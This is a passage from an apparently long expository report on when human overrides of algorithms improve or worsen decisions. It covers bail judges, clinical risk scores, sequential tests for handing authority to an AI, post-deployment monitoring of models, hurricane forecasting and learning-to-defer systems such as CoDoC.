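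A judge may override the algorithm because she is more lenient than its designers, even if she ranks defendants' risk in the same order. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she releases 80% of defendants, they compare her results with those of releasing the 80% who have the lowest risk scores. But judges detained some of those people, so the data don't show how they would have behaved if released.

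The rota helps recover the missing outcomes because it gives every judge roughly the same mix of defendants. If one judge released everyone below a given risk score, their misconduct rate would show the risk of the whole group, including people like those other judges detained. Because not every group has such a judge, Angelova and colleagues plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the defendants released, fit a straight line and extend it to a release rate of 100%. For all defendants, the line gives a misconduct rate of 14.7%. Repeating this for groups below different risk scores gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at each level of leniency.

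Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. After a correction for chance variation, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than releasing the same number of people at random. The comparison with random release is less certain. Misconduct was 15.9% among released defendants and would have been an estimated 14.7% if all defendants had been released, which implies that detained defendants were lower-risk on average than released ones. But the standard error is one percentage point for the 14.7% estimate and 14 points for the 69% estimate.

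Without the rota, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could lie anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether the detained defendants would all have behaved well or all badly. The result doesn't depend much on how far the line extends. When Angelova and colleagues stopped it at the most lenient judge and assumed only bounds for the remaining defendants, the share was still at least 87%.

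The Dane County study reached the opposite conclusion, perhaps partly because it made a different comparison. The instrument there recommended cash bail for about 35% of defendants, while the judge who saw its advice imposed bail on about 26%. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations unchanged, so the instrument's strictness counted against it. Angelova and colleagues removed differences in strictness by matching release rates. The Dane County comparison is more useful to a court that has to accept an algorithm's threshold, and the comparison at equal release rates is more useful to one that can reset it.

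#### What set the better judges apart

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and had similar experience, demographics and politics. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

The better and weaker judges used the algorithm's information in nearly the same way. To show this, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's decisions from that information alone. If the judges had decided as the model predicted, both groups would have had similar misconduct rates, slightly worse than the algorithm's. The better judges actually did better than their predicted decisions and the weaker ones did worse, so the difference between the groups probably came from information the algorithm lacked.

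The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address or a missing telephone number, which predict little, and too little to aggravating factors in the pretrial report, which predict more. In a survey of 28 judges, the weaker ones put more weight on race, and the better ones on mental health, drug use and ability to pay. The weaker judges also overreacted when an unrelated defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

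The better judges more often ordered supervision or drug treatment, which might prevent misconduct. Some of their advantage may therefore come from these conditions rather than from better prediction. If so, an algorithm that chose the same people for release without those conditions would not match the judges' results.

Each percentage point of excess misconduct in the first half of a judge's cases predicted about 0.69 points in the second half. But with roughly 600 cases per judge, most individual estimates were too noisy to reliably identify the best 10%. The "better" group in these comparisons therefore includes every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%. A hospital that wants to grant override rights by track record will face the same problem, usually with fewer cases per doctor.

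The method requires many decision-makers of varying leniency, with cases assigned to them regardless of difficulty. It may suit an emergency department that gives patients to whoever is on shift, but it does not suit a radiology department that sends its hardest scans to its best reader.

### Replaying the situation in a simulator

Developers of self-driving cars can use simulation to estimate whether each takeover by a safety driver prevented a collision. The test vehicle's logs contain the positions and speeds of the road users its sensors detected. Engineers use these logs to simulate what would have happened if the software had kept driving from the moment of the takeover, and check whether the car would have hit anything. This method doesn't require preventing drivers from intervening on real roads.

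The estimate depends on how well the simulator represents other people. After the takeover, a cyclist reacted to the human's driving, so the recording doesn't show how he would have reacted to the software's. If the simulated cyclist repeats the recorded movements, he may ride into a car that a real cyclist would have avoided. If the model makes him too good at getting out of the way, the simulation will miss collisions that would have happened.

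Engineers also have to assess what the driver did. A safety driver told to take over at the first doubt will make many unnecessary interventions, most of them harmless. These interventions count against human overrides only if they create danger, for example when the driver brakes hard in front of a lorry. Medicine has no simulator for the course of a patient's illness that is as good as those for driving.

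### Testing whether the doctor knows something extra

A doctor whose overrides make results worse can still have information that the AI lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an expert who can tell only whether each of two relevant quantities is high or low. An algorithm that measures one of them exactly can predict better than she does, even without any information about the other.

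Their method, ExpertTest, checks for such extra knowledge. Its null hypothesis is that the outcome and the expert's judgment are independent given the recorded data. In other words, among patients with identical records, those the doctor admits are no more likely to need hospital care than those she sends home. The test has four steps:

1. Pair patients whose records are identical, or as similar as possible.
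2. Toss a coin for each pair, and on heads swap the doctor's two decisions while leaving the outcomes in place.
3. Count the errors in the resulting dataset, and repeat the process many times.
4. Find the share of these datasets that have fewer errors than the real one, breaking ties at random. This is effectively the p-value.

If the null hypothesis is true, the real decisions should do no better on average than the swapped ones. A small p-value means the doctor would rarely have done so well by luck, which suggests she used something outside the record. If the paired records are similar but not identical, they may differ in ways that matter, which makes the p-value less reliable.

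Only pairs in which the two patients received different decisions and had different outcomes affect the result. Alur and colleagues' smallest test had 100 pairs, and six were of this kind. The doctors admitted the right patient in five of the six. If the decisions within each pair were swapped at random, the chance of getting all six right would be 1 in 64, and the chance of getting exactly five right, a tie with the doctors, would be 6 in 64. Counting half the ties gives 4 in 64, or 6.25%, close to the reported p-value of 0.061.

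### Doctors and the bleeding score

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. The recorded data were the nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score based on blood tests, blood pressure, pulse and a few other facts. Patients counted as needing admission if they required urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and returned to hospital within 30 days.

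| Who gets admitted | Share admitted | Decisions that were right | Patients needing admission who got it | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Guidelines treat patients with a score of 0 or 1 as safe to send home. A rule that follows them is right more often than the doctors and misses only slightly more of the patients who need care, so the score is arguably more accurate. Yet ExpertTest gave strong evidence that the doctors knew something the score leaves out. Of 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, 44 were informative, and the doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of those (p < 0.001). The doctors may have considered whether a patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse but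 are not part of the score.

The outcome measure could make the doctors look more perceptive than they were, because admitting a patient could affect his recorded outcome. If his bleeding would have stopped without urgent treatment, he might still receive it in hospital and count as having needed admission, but count as fine if sent home. A specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on such treatment, and the researchers could see readmissions, which reduces the selective labels problem. But Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for decisions that affect the outcome.

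If the doctors knew something beyond these nine inputs, the missing-at-random assumption is false. An analyst who relied on it would treat the patients sent home as typical of everyone with the same score, even though the doctors had picked out the lower-risk ones.

### Using the doctor's knowledge without the override

The bleeding study justifies keeping doctors as a source of information, because no algorithm restricted to those nine inputs could capture everything they know, but not letting them overrule the score. The same doctors admitted about three quarters of the patients who didn't need admission, and the test doesn't measure whether their departures from the score do more good than harm.

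A hospital could ask doctors about blood thinners, or use their assessments as an input, and then let the algorithm decide. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) similarly proposes that the car-parts retailer's buyers choose which products to stock, and that the algorithm use those choices to allocate stock to stores. Angelova and colleagues also suggest that algorithms could include the private information that skilled judges use.

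This arrangement has limits. A doctor can slant her input to get the decision she wants, and no form can have a field for every unexpected fact, such as the broken leg in Meehl's example. Overrides may therefore still be justified in exceptional situations, even if routine ones do harm.

A high p-value wouldn't justify removing the doctor either. The sample may be too small to reveal what she knows, and Alur and colleagues warn that there are often other reasons to prefer a human decision-maker. The test also works poorly on complex data such as scans, because no two are identical. The hospital could instead pair scans that the AI scored the same, which would test whether the doctor adds anything to that particular AI.

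### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

ExpertTest gives the same result however a hospital weighs misses against needless admissions, because swapping two correct decisions always creates one of each. But the net value of overrides depends on those weights.

In the scan example, suppose that 60 of the 340 right overrides catch disease the AI missed, while the other 280 cancel false alarms. Of the 460 wrong overrides, 20 dismiss disease the AI found and 440 raise false alarms. Let a false alarm cost one unit and a miss cost ten:

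Harm prevented: 60 × 10 + 280 = 880

Harm caused: 20 × 10 + 440 = 640

The overrides still add 120 errors, but they now produce a net benefit of 240 units. They are worth keeping whenever a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. However, this conclusion depends heavily on just 80 scans. If each count is subject to chance, the 95% range for the net benefit is roughly 60 to 420 units. Giving rare errors a heavy weight also magnifies random variation in their frequency.

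The hospital should choose the cost ratio before it sees the results, or people will be tempted to pick the one that favours their side. Alternatively, it can test a range of ratios, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did, and report at which ratios the data rule out one system being better and at which the question remains open.

In the bleeding study, about 1,500 patients needed admission. Admitting only the patients who scored above 1 would have missed roughly 15 more of them than the doctors did, but spared roughly 190 other patients a needless admission. The doctors' decisions are therefore better if one miss is worse than about a dozen needless admissions. The published percentages are rounded, so the true ratio could be quite different.

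Weighting outcomes by their social cost doesn't always change the result. When Angelova and colleagues weighted each type of misconduct this way, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 91%. The cost of detention mattered far more. They estimate that using the algorithm at the judges' release rates would save about $2.8 million a year through fewer offences. They also estimate that releasing everyone would recover about $58 million a year in earnings and government benefits, with a lower misconduct rate than under the judges, although the total number of offences would rise.

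### Disasters too rare to appear in the sample

Cost weighting fails when the worst cases never occur in the data. Suppose none of the hospital's 800 overrides in a quarter averted a disaster. By a standard rule of thumb, an event that doesn't occur in *n* independent cases could still have a true rate as high as 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Overrides could therefore still be averting as many as three disasters a quarter on average.

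The hospital can instead estimate the value of such overrides in parts. Suppose incident reports from many hospitals suggest that the AI fails disastrously on one scan in 50,000. The hospital adds known failures to a set of test scans and finds that doctors catch 60% of them. At 10,000 scans a quarter, doctors would then avert an average of 0.12 disasters a quarter. If a disaster is as bad as 1,000 ordinary errors, and all ordinary errors count equally, this benefit exactly cancels the harm of the 120 extra errors. With the other estimates unchanged, the overrides would be worth keeping only if the AI failed disastrously on more than one scan in 50,000.

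The 60% is probably too optimistic. Doctors who expect planted failures look harder than doctors who have seen the AI work well for months, and the nursing students in the Ohio State study did worst when the AI was most wrong. Overrides can also cause disasters, as when a startled driver swerves into another lane, so a hospital can't assume that human control lowers the risk of rare disasters.

The hospital can't wait for its own data to answer the question either. At one failure in 50,000 scans, it would take about 15 years to see a dozen failures, and the hospital would have replaced the AI long before then.

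## Detecting the crossing point over time

An audit of one quarter's overrides covers one version of the AI, one mix of patients and one group of doctors. All three change, and even a small change can reverse the result. For example, suppose doctors are right on 90% of scans and are equally likely to keep a reading whether it is right or wrong. By the formula for the crossing point, they would be right in 55% of their overrides against an AI with 88% accuracy. If a software update raised the AI's accuracy to 92%, they would be right in only 44%, and their overrides would make results worse instead of better.

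Human overrides can also go from making results worse to making them better. Chignell and colleagues warn that a successful model may stop fitting the data as the decision problem changes, which could happen when a hospital buys new scanners. Doctors may also learn when to defer to the AI, though practice doesn't guarantee it. Chignell and colleagues cite a 1965 study in which clinicians received immediate feedback on their judgments and still did worse than an equation that gave four variables equal weight.

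Chignell and colleagues' framework, the Model Mastery Lifecycle, traces a task from human supervision of the AI to AI autonomy. They do not specify how an organisation can tell which stage a task has reached, but they compare the handover decision to a statistical test. Handing over too early is a Type I error and handing over too late is a Type II error, and they would guard more strictly against the Type I error.

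A hospital can build that preference into a continuous test, but continuous checks of any kind are rare. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

### Why weekly p-values give false alarms

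If a hospital computes a p-value every week and hands authority to the AI once it falls below 5%, its chance of a false alarm is well above 5%. The 5% error rate applies to a single test on a sample whose size the hospital fixed in advance. Suppose overrides neither help nor harm. If the hospital tests each week's new overrides separately, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95⁵²). Testing the running total instead reduces this to roughly one in three, because each week's total overlaps heavily with the last. If the hospital never stopped testing, a false alarm would eventually be certain.

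### A sequential test on the overridden scans

The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed for quality control in factories, allows a check after every case. In the scan example it works like this:

1. Choose two rates to compare. If the AI is right in 45% of overrides, 800 overrides remove 80 errors a quarter on balance, and the doctors should keep their authority. If the AI is right in 57.5%, the overrides add 120 errors, and the hospital should hand over.
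2. Choose acceptable error rates. Here the hospital accepts a 1% chance of handing over if the true rate is 45%, and a 10% chance of keeping human authority if it is 57.5%.
3. Start a score at zero and update it whenever the right answer to an overridden scan arrives. If the AI was right, add ln(0.575/0.45) = 0.245. If the doctor was right, subtract 0.258, because ln(0.425/0.55) = −0.258.
4. Hand over if the score reaches ln(0.90/0.01) = 4.50. Keep human authority if it falls to ln(0.10/0.99) = −2.29. Between these limits, continue.

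The score is the natural logarithm of a ratio: the likelihood of the results under the 57.5% rate divided by their likelihood under the 45% rate. At a score of 4.50, the results are 90 times as likely under the 57.5% rate. The test ends in a handover 90% of the time if the true rate is 57.5%, so it can do so only about one ninetieth as often, or 1% of the time, if the true rate is 45%.

The hospital sees about 62 overrides a week. Suppose the AI was right in 36 of the 62 overrides in the first week. The score is then 36 × 0.245 − 26 × 0.258 = 2.11, and the test continues. If the AI is right in 37 of 62 the next week, the score reaches 4.73 and the hospital hands decision authority to the AI.

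At a true rate of 57.5%, the score rises by an average of about 0.031 per override (0.575 × 0.245 − 0.425 × 0.258). The average final score is 0.9 × 4.50 − 0.1 × 2.29 = 3.82. Dividing the final score by the rise per override gives an average of about 120 overrides, or two weeks of cases plus the wait for outcomes. If the true rate is 45%, the test takes an average of about 70 overrides. An unlucky run can take much longer than these averages. A test with a fixed sample size and the same error rates would need about 205 overrides in either case.

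The specified error rates hold only at the two chosen values. If the AI is right in exactly half of overrides, the test has about a 20% chance of ending in a handover. A handover would do little harm in that case, because both arrangements produce the same number of errors.

A more serious problem is that the score counts every error equally. When a miss was ten times as bad as a false alarm, the doctors' overrides were worth keeping even though only 42.5% were right, but this test would probably have ended their authority. The hospital could instead test the two kinds of override separately. With the same weighting, reporting disease when the AI reported none is worthwhile if the doctor is right more than 1 time in 11 (9%), while dismissing disease that the AI reported is worthwhile only if she is right more than 10 times in 11 (91%). The doctors narrowly met both standards, at 12% and 93%.

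### Charts and running intervals

The sequential test suits a single decision about one version of an AI. A hospital that has settled who has authority, and wants to know when to change that, would do better with a cumulative-sum chart, which uses the same scores but resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative. Without the reset, a long period of good overrides would build up a large negative total, which the AI's later successes would first have to cancel. With the alarm set at 4.50, the chart would give a false alarm about once a year while the AI was right in 45% of overrides. If that rate jumped to 57.5%, the chart would raise the alarm after about two weeks of overrides. After a handover, a similar chart can detect a decline in the AI's performance, with a separate threshold for returning authority to humans.

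A confidence sequence is useful when managers want to know how large the effect is, or can't agree on two rates to compare. It is a range that the hospital recalculates after every case, with (say) a 95% chance that every one of the ranges contains the true value. The hospital can therefore look as often as it likes and stop for any reason. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how neural networks work, gives a simple construction. It spends a shrinking share of the permitted 5% error on each look, so that the total never exceeds 5%. After *n* cases with permitted error *δ*, the range extends on either side of the observed rate by

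√[ln(π²*n*² / 3*δ*) / 2*n*]

If the AI was right in 57.5% of 800 overrides, this gives a range of 47% to 68%. An ordinary 95% interval would run from 54% to 61%. The hospital would need about 1,700 overrides, or just over six months, before the sequence excluded 50%. Statisticians have formulas that give narrower ranges, but any method that allows stopping at any time is always somewhat less precise.

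Related methods can separate a decline in the AI from a change in the patients. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) monitors a model that scores loans by default risk. Each month it takes the number of defaults as given and tests whether they still fall mainly on the loans with the worst scores, so a recession that raises defaults across all scores doesn't trigger an alarm. A hospital could do the same with an AI that ranks patients by risk, so that a bad flu season wouldn't look like a failing model. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) similarly argues for methods that react only to harmful shifts, because harmless ones shouldn't trigger costly interventions.

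### Monitoring in hospitals

Recent clinical work has mostly monitored the AI rather than human overrides. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe the monitoring of 17 imaging algorithms that the Mayo Clinic has deployed since 2019, and note that few reports of practical experience exist. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study, used cumulative-sum charts to track the output of commercial chest X-ray programs, adjusted for patients' age and sex. The charts signal when a program starts to report a finding unusually often or rarely.

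Such a chart doesn't need outcome data, so it can give a warning within days. But it can't distinguish a program that has begun to raise false alarms from a population that has become sicker, especially since age and sex capture only part of the difference between patients. It also doesn't show whether doctors' overrides help. A hospital could use it as an early warning and then examine the overrides.

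### What can break detection

Late outcomes are the most common obstacle. If doctors need a year of follow-up to settle whether a scan was normal, a hospital that records two weeks of overrides must wait a year to judge them, and the result will describe the AI as it was a year earlier. Storage rules can make this worse. The monitoring platform in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* kept raw data for 30 days, and the researchers extracted one site's data too late to reanalyse part of it. A hospital needs to keep the AI's output at least until the outcomes are known.

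Outcomes that arrive at different speeds are more dangerous because they can bias the test. In the example with unequal costs, doctors reported disease that the AI had not found in 500 of the 800 overrides, and the AI was right in 440 of those. Suppose biopsies settle these 500 cases within days, while the other 300 take a year. A single test would reach the handover limit after about 25 outcomes, all from the group in which the doctors are usually wrong. The hospital can avoid this by giving every override the same follow-up period and entering the results in the order the doctors made the overrides.

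Expert review can replace some missing outcomes, but it is slow and expensive. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) builds on a method that combines a few expert labels with many AI predictions. For example, a second AI might judge all 800 overrides and find the original AI right in 60%. Experts then review a random 100 and find that the second AI overstated the original's success by three percentage points. The corrected estimate is 57%. If the second AI is accurate, this estimate is more precise than one based on the 100 reviews alone, and the random sample protects against bias even if the second AI is inaccurate. When the decision itself makes the outcome unobservable, the hospital has to estimate override outcomes by the methods already described.

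Individual doctors may also make too few overrides to be judged separately. If 20 doctors share the 800 overrides equally, each makes 40 a quarter, and a separate sequential test would take about nine months for each doctor. Running 20 tests raises the chance of wrongly ending at least one doctor's authority from 1% to as much as 18%.

A multilevel model helps by estimating the share of each doctor's overrides that are right from both her own record and her colleagues'. Suppose the true share has a mean of 42.5% across doctors and a standard deviation of eight points. A doctor who was right in 24 of her 40 overrides (60%) would receive an estimate of about 51%, because luck probably accounts for half of her lead over the average. That estimate is a reason to treat her differently from other doctors, but it isn't enough to show that her overrides help. The model also pulls down the estimates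 of doctors who really are exceptional, so it works best when it includes known differences between doctors, such as the type of scan each one reads.

The test takes longer when the override rate falls, because there are fewer overrides to examine. If the doctors overrode the AI 80 times a quarter instead of 800, the test would take about 20 weeks. A falling rate could mean that doctors have learned to save overrides for cases in which they know better, or that they have stopped checking the AI's output. If they have become more selective, the remaining overrides should be right more often than before.

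After a complete handover there are no overrides. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that a hospital also loses its usual audits of discrepancies between readers, and suggests that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays the AI has passed as normal. In the scan example, where doctors' independent readings differ from the AI's on 12% of scans, a random 5% sample would yield about 60 disagreements a quarter. The same sequential test would then take about six months, so a hospital relying on it alone could be slow to notice that it should take authority back.

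A score built up against one version of the model may not apply to the next. If the supplier releases a version every three months and outcomes take a year, each version is replaced before the hospital knows its outcomes. The hospital can partly make up for this by running the new version on old scans whose answers it knows and comparing the results with the doctors' independent first readings. It still won't know how doctors would have reacted to the new version's answers.

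Finally, doctors may behave differently because their overrides are being tracked. A doctor who fears a bad record may accept an AI recommendation she doubts, while one who wants to keep her authority may take unusual care until the test is over. Permanent monitoring gives doctors less reason to take extra care for only a few weeks, but they still have an incentive to avoid overrides that might count against them.

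### Computer-assisted chess

Two fields have long records of what people add as machines improve. One is correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move. The Washington Times (2016) reported that the world championship's organisers allowed chess programs, known as engines, because they could not realistically police a ban. The champion at the time, Leonardo Ljubicic, said it was impossible to achieve any significant result without them.

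People still had plenty to contribute. *The Rise and Fall*, an undated history on a personal website, dates the first event for human-computer pairs to 1998, when Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov drew 3–3. It describes how human partners chose between engines that disagreed and made an engine search a promising line more deeply. *Talking modern correspondence chess*, an article by the software company ChessBase, claimed that even AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, would have struggled to win one game against such a pair. This was an untested opinion in an article promoting a database.

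*Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), by the winner of the 32nd world correspondence championship, describes how the human contribution faded. Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with a score of +12, meaning 12 more wins than losses. Edwards won a North American event with +9 in 1996, when engines were too weak to affect play much. In 2017 he beat the reigning Russian champion with a new twelfth move that people and engines had overlooked. But he won his world title, in a final that began in 2020, with only +2, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. Strong events now regularly end without a single win.

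Edwards blames engines based on neural networks, which he says changed everything within two years. In one game of the final, he followed a long plan that the engines did not foresee. He spent 37 moves inducing his opponent to advance a pawn one square. He then saw that the next step would take more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, long enough for his opponent to claim a draw under the rules of chess, and the game was drawn.

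The decline was slow at first and rapid at the end, but it doesn't show that a crossing point was reached. Because both players have engines, the scores measure how much one human adds compared with another. Nearly every game would be drawn if everyone accepted the engine's best move, but the same would happen if people still made small improvements that no longer changed the result. Finding a crossing point would require matches between human-engine pairs and the same engines playing alone.

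### Forecasters and weather models

Weather forecasting offers better evidence because forecasters edit the output of computer models, and the actual weather soon shows whether the edits helped. The US Weather Prediction Center's *WPC Verification* compares the center's rain forecasts with the models' for every year from 1993 to 2024.

*Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues, 2014) compares two decades of rain forecasts by human forecasters and by models. It uses the threat score, which divides correct forecasts of heavy rain by the sum of correct forecasts, misses and false alarms. One leading US model improved from 0.14 in 1993 to 0.25 in 2012, yet forecasters stayed 20–40% ahead of the two main US models on next-day rain of at least an inch. At its long-term rate of improvement, the model would have needed about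 13 years to reach the forecasters' score at the time. An earlier calculation, for 2001, had put the gap at 14 years. The forecasters kept their lead because they used the models, so every improvement in a model also improved their starting point.

The result changed when Novak and colleagues compared the forecasters with stronger models. A program that combined several models and corrected their known biases did about as well as the forecasters on rain in 2012. A bias-corrected set of European forecasts did significantly better than the forecasters on maximum temperatures five to seven days ahead. Whether human edits added anything therefore depended on the model used for comparison, and a weak or uncorrected model would not have shown that automated forecasts could match or beat the forecasters.

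Forecasters improved one standard temperature forecast most when they made large changes to it. Small edits reduced its error by about 5%, and rare edits of more than 8°F reduced it by about 15%. Novak and colleagues did not test large edits against the best corrected guidance, so this shows only that forecasters could recognise large errors in a mediocre model's forecasts.

Hurricane forecasting has come closest to a clear crossing point. The US National Hurricane Center began using a Google DeepMind model in June 2025. The table gives average errors for that season from *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), with the official human forecast first in each pair and the DeepMind model second.

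| Hours ahead | Atlantic track (nautical miles) | Eastern Pacific track (nautical miles) | Atlantic wind speed (knots) | Eastern Pacific wind speed (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 / 26.4 | 27.3 / 27.5 | 9.3 / 9.4 | 7.9 / 8.6 |
| 48 | 49.2 / 41.4 | 41.1 / 38.7 | 13.1 / 12.3 | 10.3 / 11.5 |
| 72 | 81.4 / 66.5 | 52.6 / 45.3 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 10.5 / 12.9 |
| 96 | 113.9 / 111.7 | 77.8 / 56.7 | 17.2 / 17.3 | 14.5 / 15.9 |
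| 120 | 168.5 / 173.1 | 111.9 / 87.3 | 20.4 / 21.9 | 14.2 / 16.7 |

Forecasters could often see the DeepMind output before they issued their own forecast, so comparing the two is like comparing doctors who use AI with the AI alone. Where the official forecast had the larger error, following the model would have been more accurate on average. Cangialosi and colleagues call the model's advantage on Atlantic tracks slight, but at 72 hours its error was 18% lower. In the eastern Pacific, forecasters did worse than the model on tracks from 48 hours onward but better on wind speed at every range, so a single rule for all hurricane forecasts would have been wrong for either tracks or wind speed. Under the Model Mastery Lifecycle, one task can be in several stages at once.

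With few storms in one season and a dozen models compared, the top model may have ranked first partly by luck. But the DeepMind model continued to perform well. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that by 6 September 2026 it was beating official track forecasts by as much as 30% at five days and matching official intensity forecasts. When Hurricane Isaias approached in October, conventional models initially pointed towards southeastern Louisiana. The DeepMind model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026).

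The Hurricane Center has responded by keeping its forecasters but changing their starting point. In 2026 it added the DeepMind model to some of the blended forecasts its specialists consult, as The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports. People may still do better in some cases. Between 2023 and 2025, official forecasts of rapidly strengthening storms were generally more accurate than the models in the Atlantic and, at short range, in the Pacific. Most of that period came before the DeepMind model, though, so the advantage may not last.

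Forecasters also keep the forecast steady, which average error doesn't measure. Models can shift a storm's predicted track sharply every six or twelve hours, while forecasters wait to see whether a shift persists. Local 10 explains that the Hurricane Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for steadiness because officials planning an evacuation need it. When Hurricane Lowell passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, the DeepMind model had the lower average error, but its predicted track jumped around far more. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, judged that the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. If the center tested overrides on track error alone, it would count this caution as a mistake.

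## Choosing between human and AI case by case

Whether a human or an AI should decide can vary even within a single yes-or-no question. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked volunteers on a citizen-science website to judge from video clips whether blood vessels in mouse brains were flowing or blocked. The volunteers then received advice from simulated AIs that were equally accurate overall but made different kinds of error. Novices improved but stayed below the AI's accuracy, while the most skilled volunteers could generally tell when to follow it. Volunteers were also better at recognising flowing vessels, so they found it easier to reject advice from an AI whose typical mistake was to call a flowing vessel blocked. Who should decide therefore depended on the person and the kind of case.

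### The basic rule

A deferral rule sends a case to the human only if

human's expected loss + cost of human time < AI's expected loss

The expected loss is the probability of each kind of error multiplied by the harm it does. If all errors are equally harmful, it is just the error rate. Suppose a hospital prices human time at two points of error, meaning that it would accept up to two extra errors to save its doctors 100 readings. Its AI makes 800 errors on 10,000 scans, which fall into three types:

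| Type of scan | Scans | AI error rate | Doctors' error rate | Doctors' rate plus time | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 5,000 | 3% | 8% | 10% | AI |
| Implant | 1,500 | 20% | 12% | 14% | doctor |
| Post-surgery | 3,500 | 10% | 9% | 11% | AI |

Doctors reading every scan would make 895 errors and the AI would make 800, so the AI would be the better choice if one of them had to read them all. The deferral rule reduces errors to 680 by giving doctors the implant scans, on which they make 120 fewer errors than the AI. Doctors are also slightly better on post-surgery scans, but the rule leaves those to the AI because doctors would prevent only 35 errors, and the hospital values the time they would need as much as preventing 70.

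### Learning the rule from data

A hospital seldom knows in advance which types of scan to separate. The oldest solution, from C. K. Chow's work in the 1950s, is to send a case to a human when the AI's confidence falls below a threshold. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute criticizes this approach for ignoring how well the human will do. On blurred scans, for example, the AI might be wrong 20% of the time and doctors 25%. A threshold would still send those scans to the doctors, which would waste their time and add errors.

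Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag proposed in 2020 to train the predictor and the deferral rule together, an approach known as learning to defer. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) set out the method in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*. The model gets one extra possible answer, "defer", and divides a total weight of 1 among all its answers. Its loss on each training case is

−log(weight on the true answer) − *k* × log(weight on "defer")

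where *k* is 1 if the human was right on that case and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards the model for favouring the true answer. The second rewards it for deferring, but only on cases the human got right.

Suppose that on one kind of implant scan, the likelier answer is right 80% of the time and doctors are right 88% of the time. The average loss is lowest when the weights on the likelier answer, the other answer and "defer" are in the ratio 80 : 20 : 88, or about 43%, 11% and 47%. "Defer" has the largest weight, so the scan goes to a doctor. The same formula would also send post-surgery scans to a doctor, because doctors are right 91% of the time on those and the likelier answer is right 90% of the time, and this basic version ignores the time doctors spend. To prevent that, the hospital would have to require doctors to lead by more than two points before a scan is deferred.

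*Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020) applied a similar idea to antibiotic prescriptions. Its algorithm could either choose a treatment or leave the decision to the doctor, with an adjustable reward for leaving it. Once the algorithm left more than 40% of cases to doctors, its advantage over them on the remaining cases grew, because it kept the cases on which doctors did worst. An organisation that wants to hand over decisions cautiously could start with the cases such an algorithm keeps.

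### CoDoC

Joint training requires access to the predictor, but hospitals often buy locked diagnostic AI, which regulators don't allow them to modify. Researchers at Google and DeepMind built CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) to work with a locked AI. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*.

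CoDoC learns from the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis in each past case. It estimates how often the AI and the clinicians are right at each score, and defers to the clinicians at scores where they do better. The hospital chooses how to weigh missed disease against false alarms. With few past cases, the estimates vary erratically from one score to the next, so CoDoC smooths them. On large datasets, smoothing performed almost the same as a simple search for the best thresholds, but it did better on a US dataset that had only 26 cancers to learn from.

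Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 British women. Two radiologists normally read each woman's scans, with a third opinion if needed. If CoDoC had decided which scans to send through that process, the number of readings per case would have fallen from 2.1 to 0.7 and the number of women recalled from 48 to 41 per 1,000, with the same share of cancers detected. The abstract reports 25% fewer false positives, but the published rates imply a reduction of about a fifth. In the US dataset, the false-positive rate was 9.1% with CoDoC and 15.5% with a single radiologist, and CoDoC more than halved the number of readings. It detected the same share of cancers, but the test set contained only about 30 cancers.

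The tuberculosis results are the most useful for deciding whether to keep a human involved. Five commercial programs read chest X-rays from screening centres in Dhaka, and all five did better than the radiologists on average. Three still improved when CoDoC sent some X-rays to a radiologist. The other two gained almost nothing, even when Dvijotham and colleagues gave CoDoC every advantage, including letting it learn from the test data. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before paying for a deferral system.

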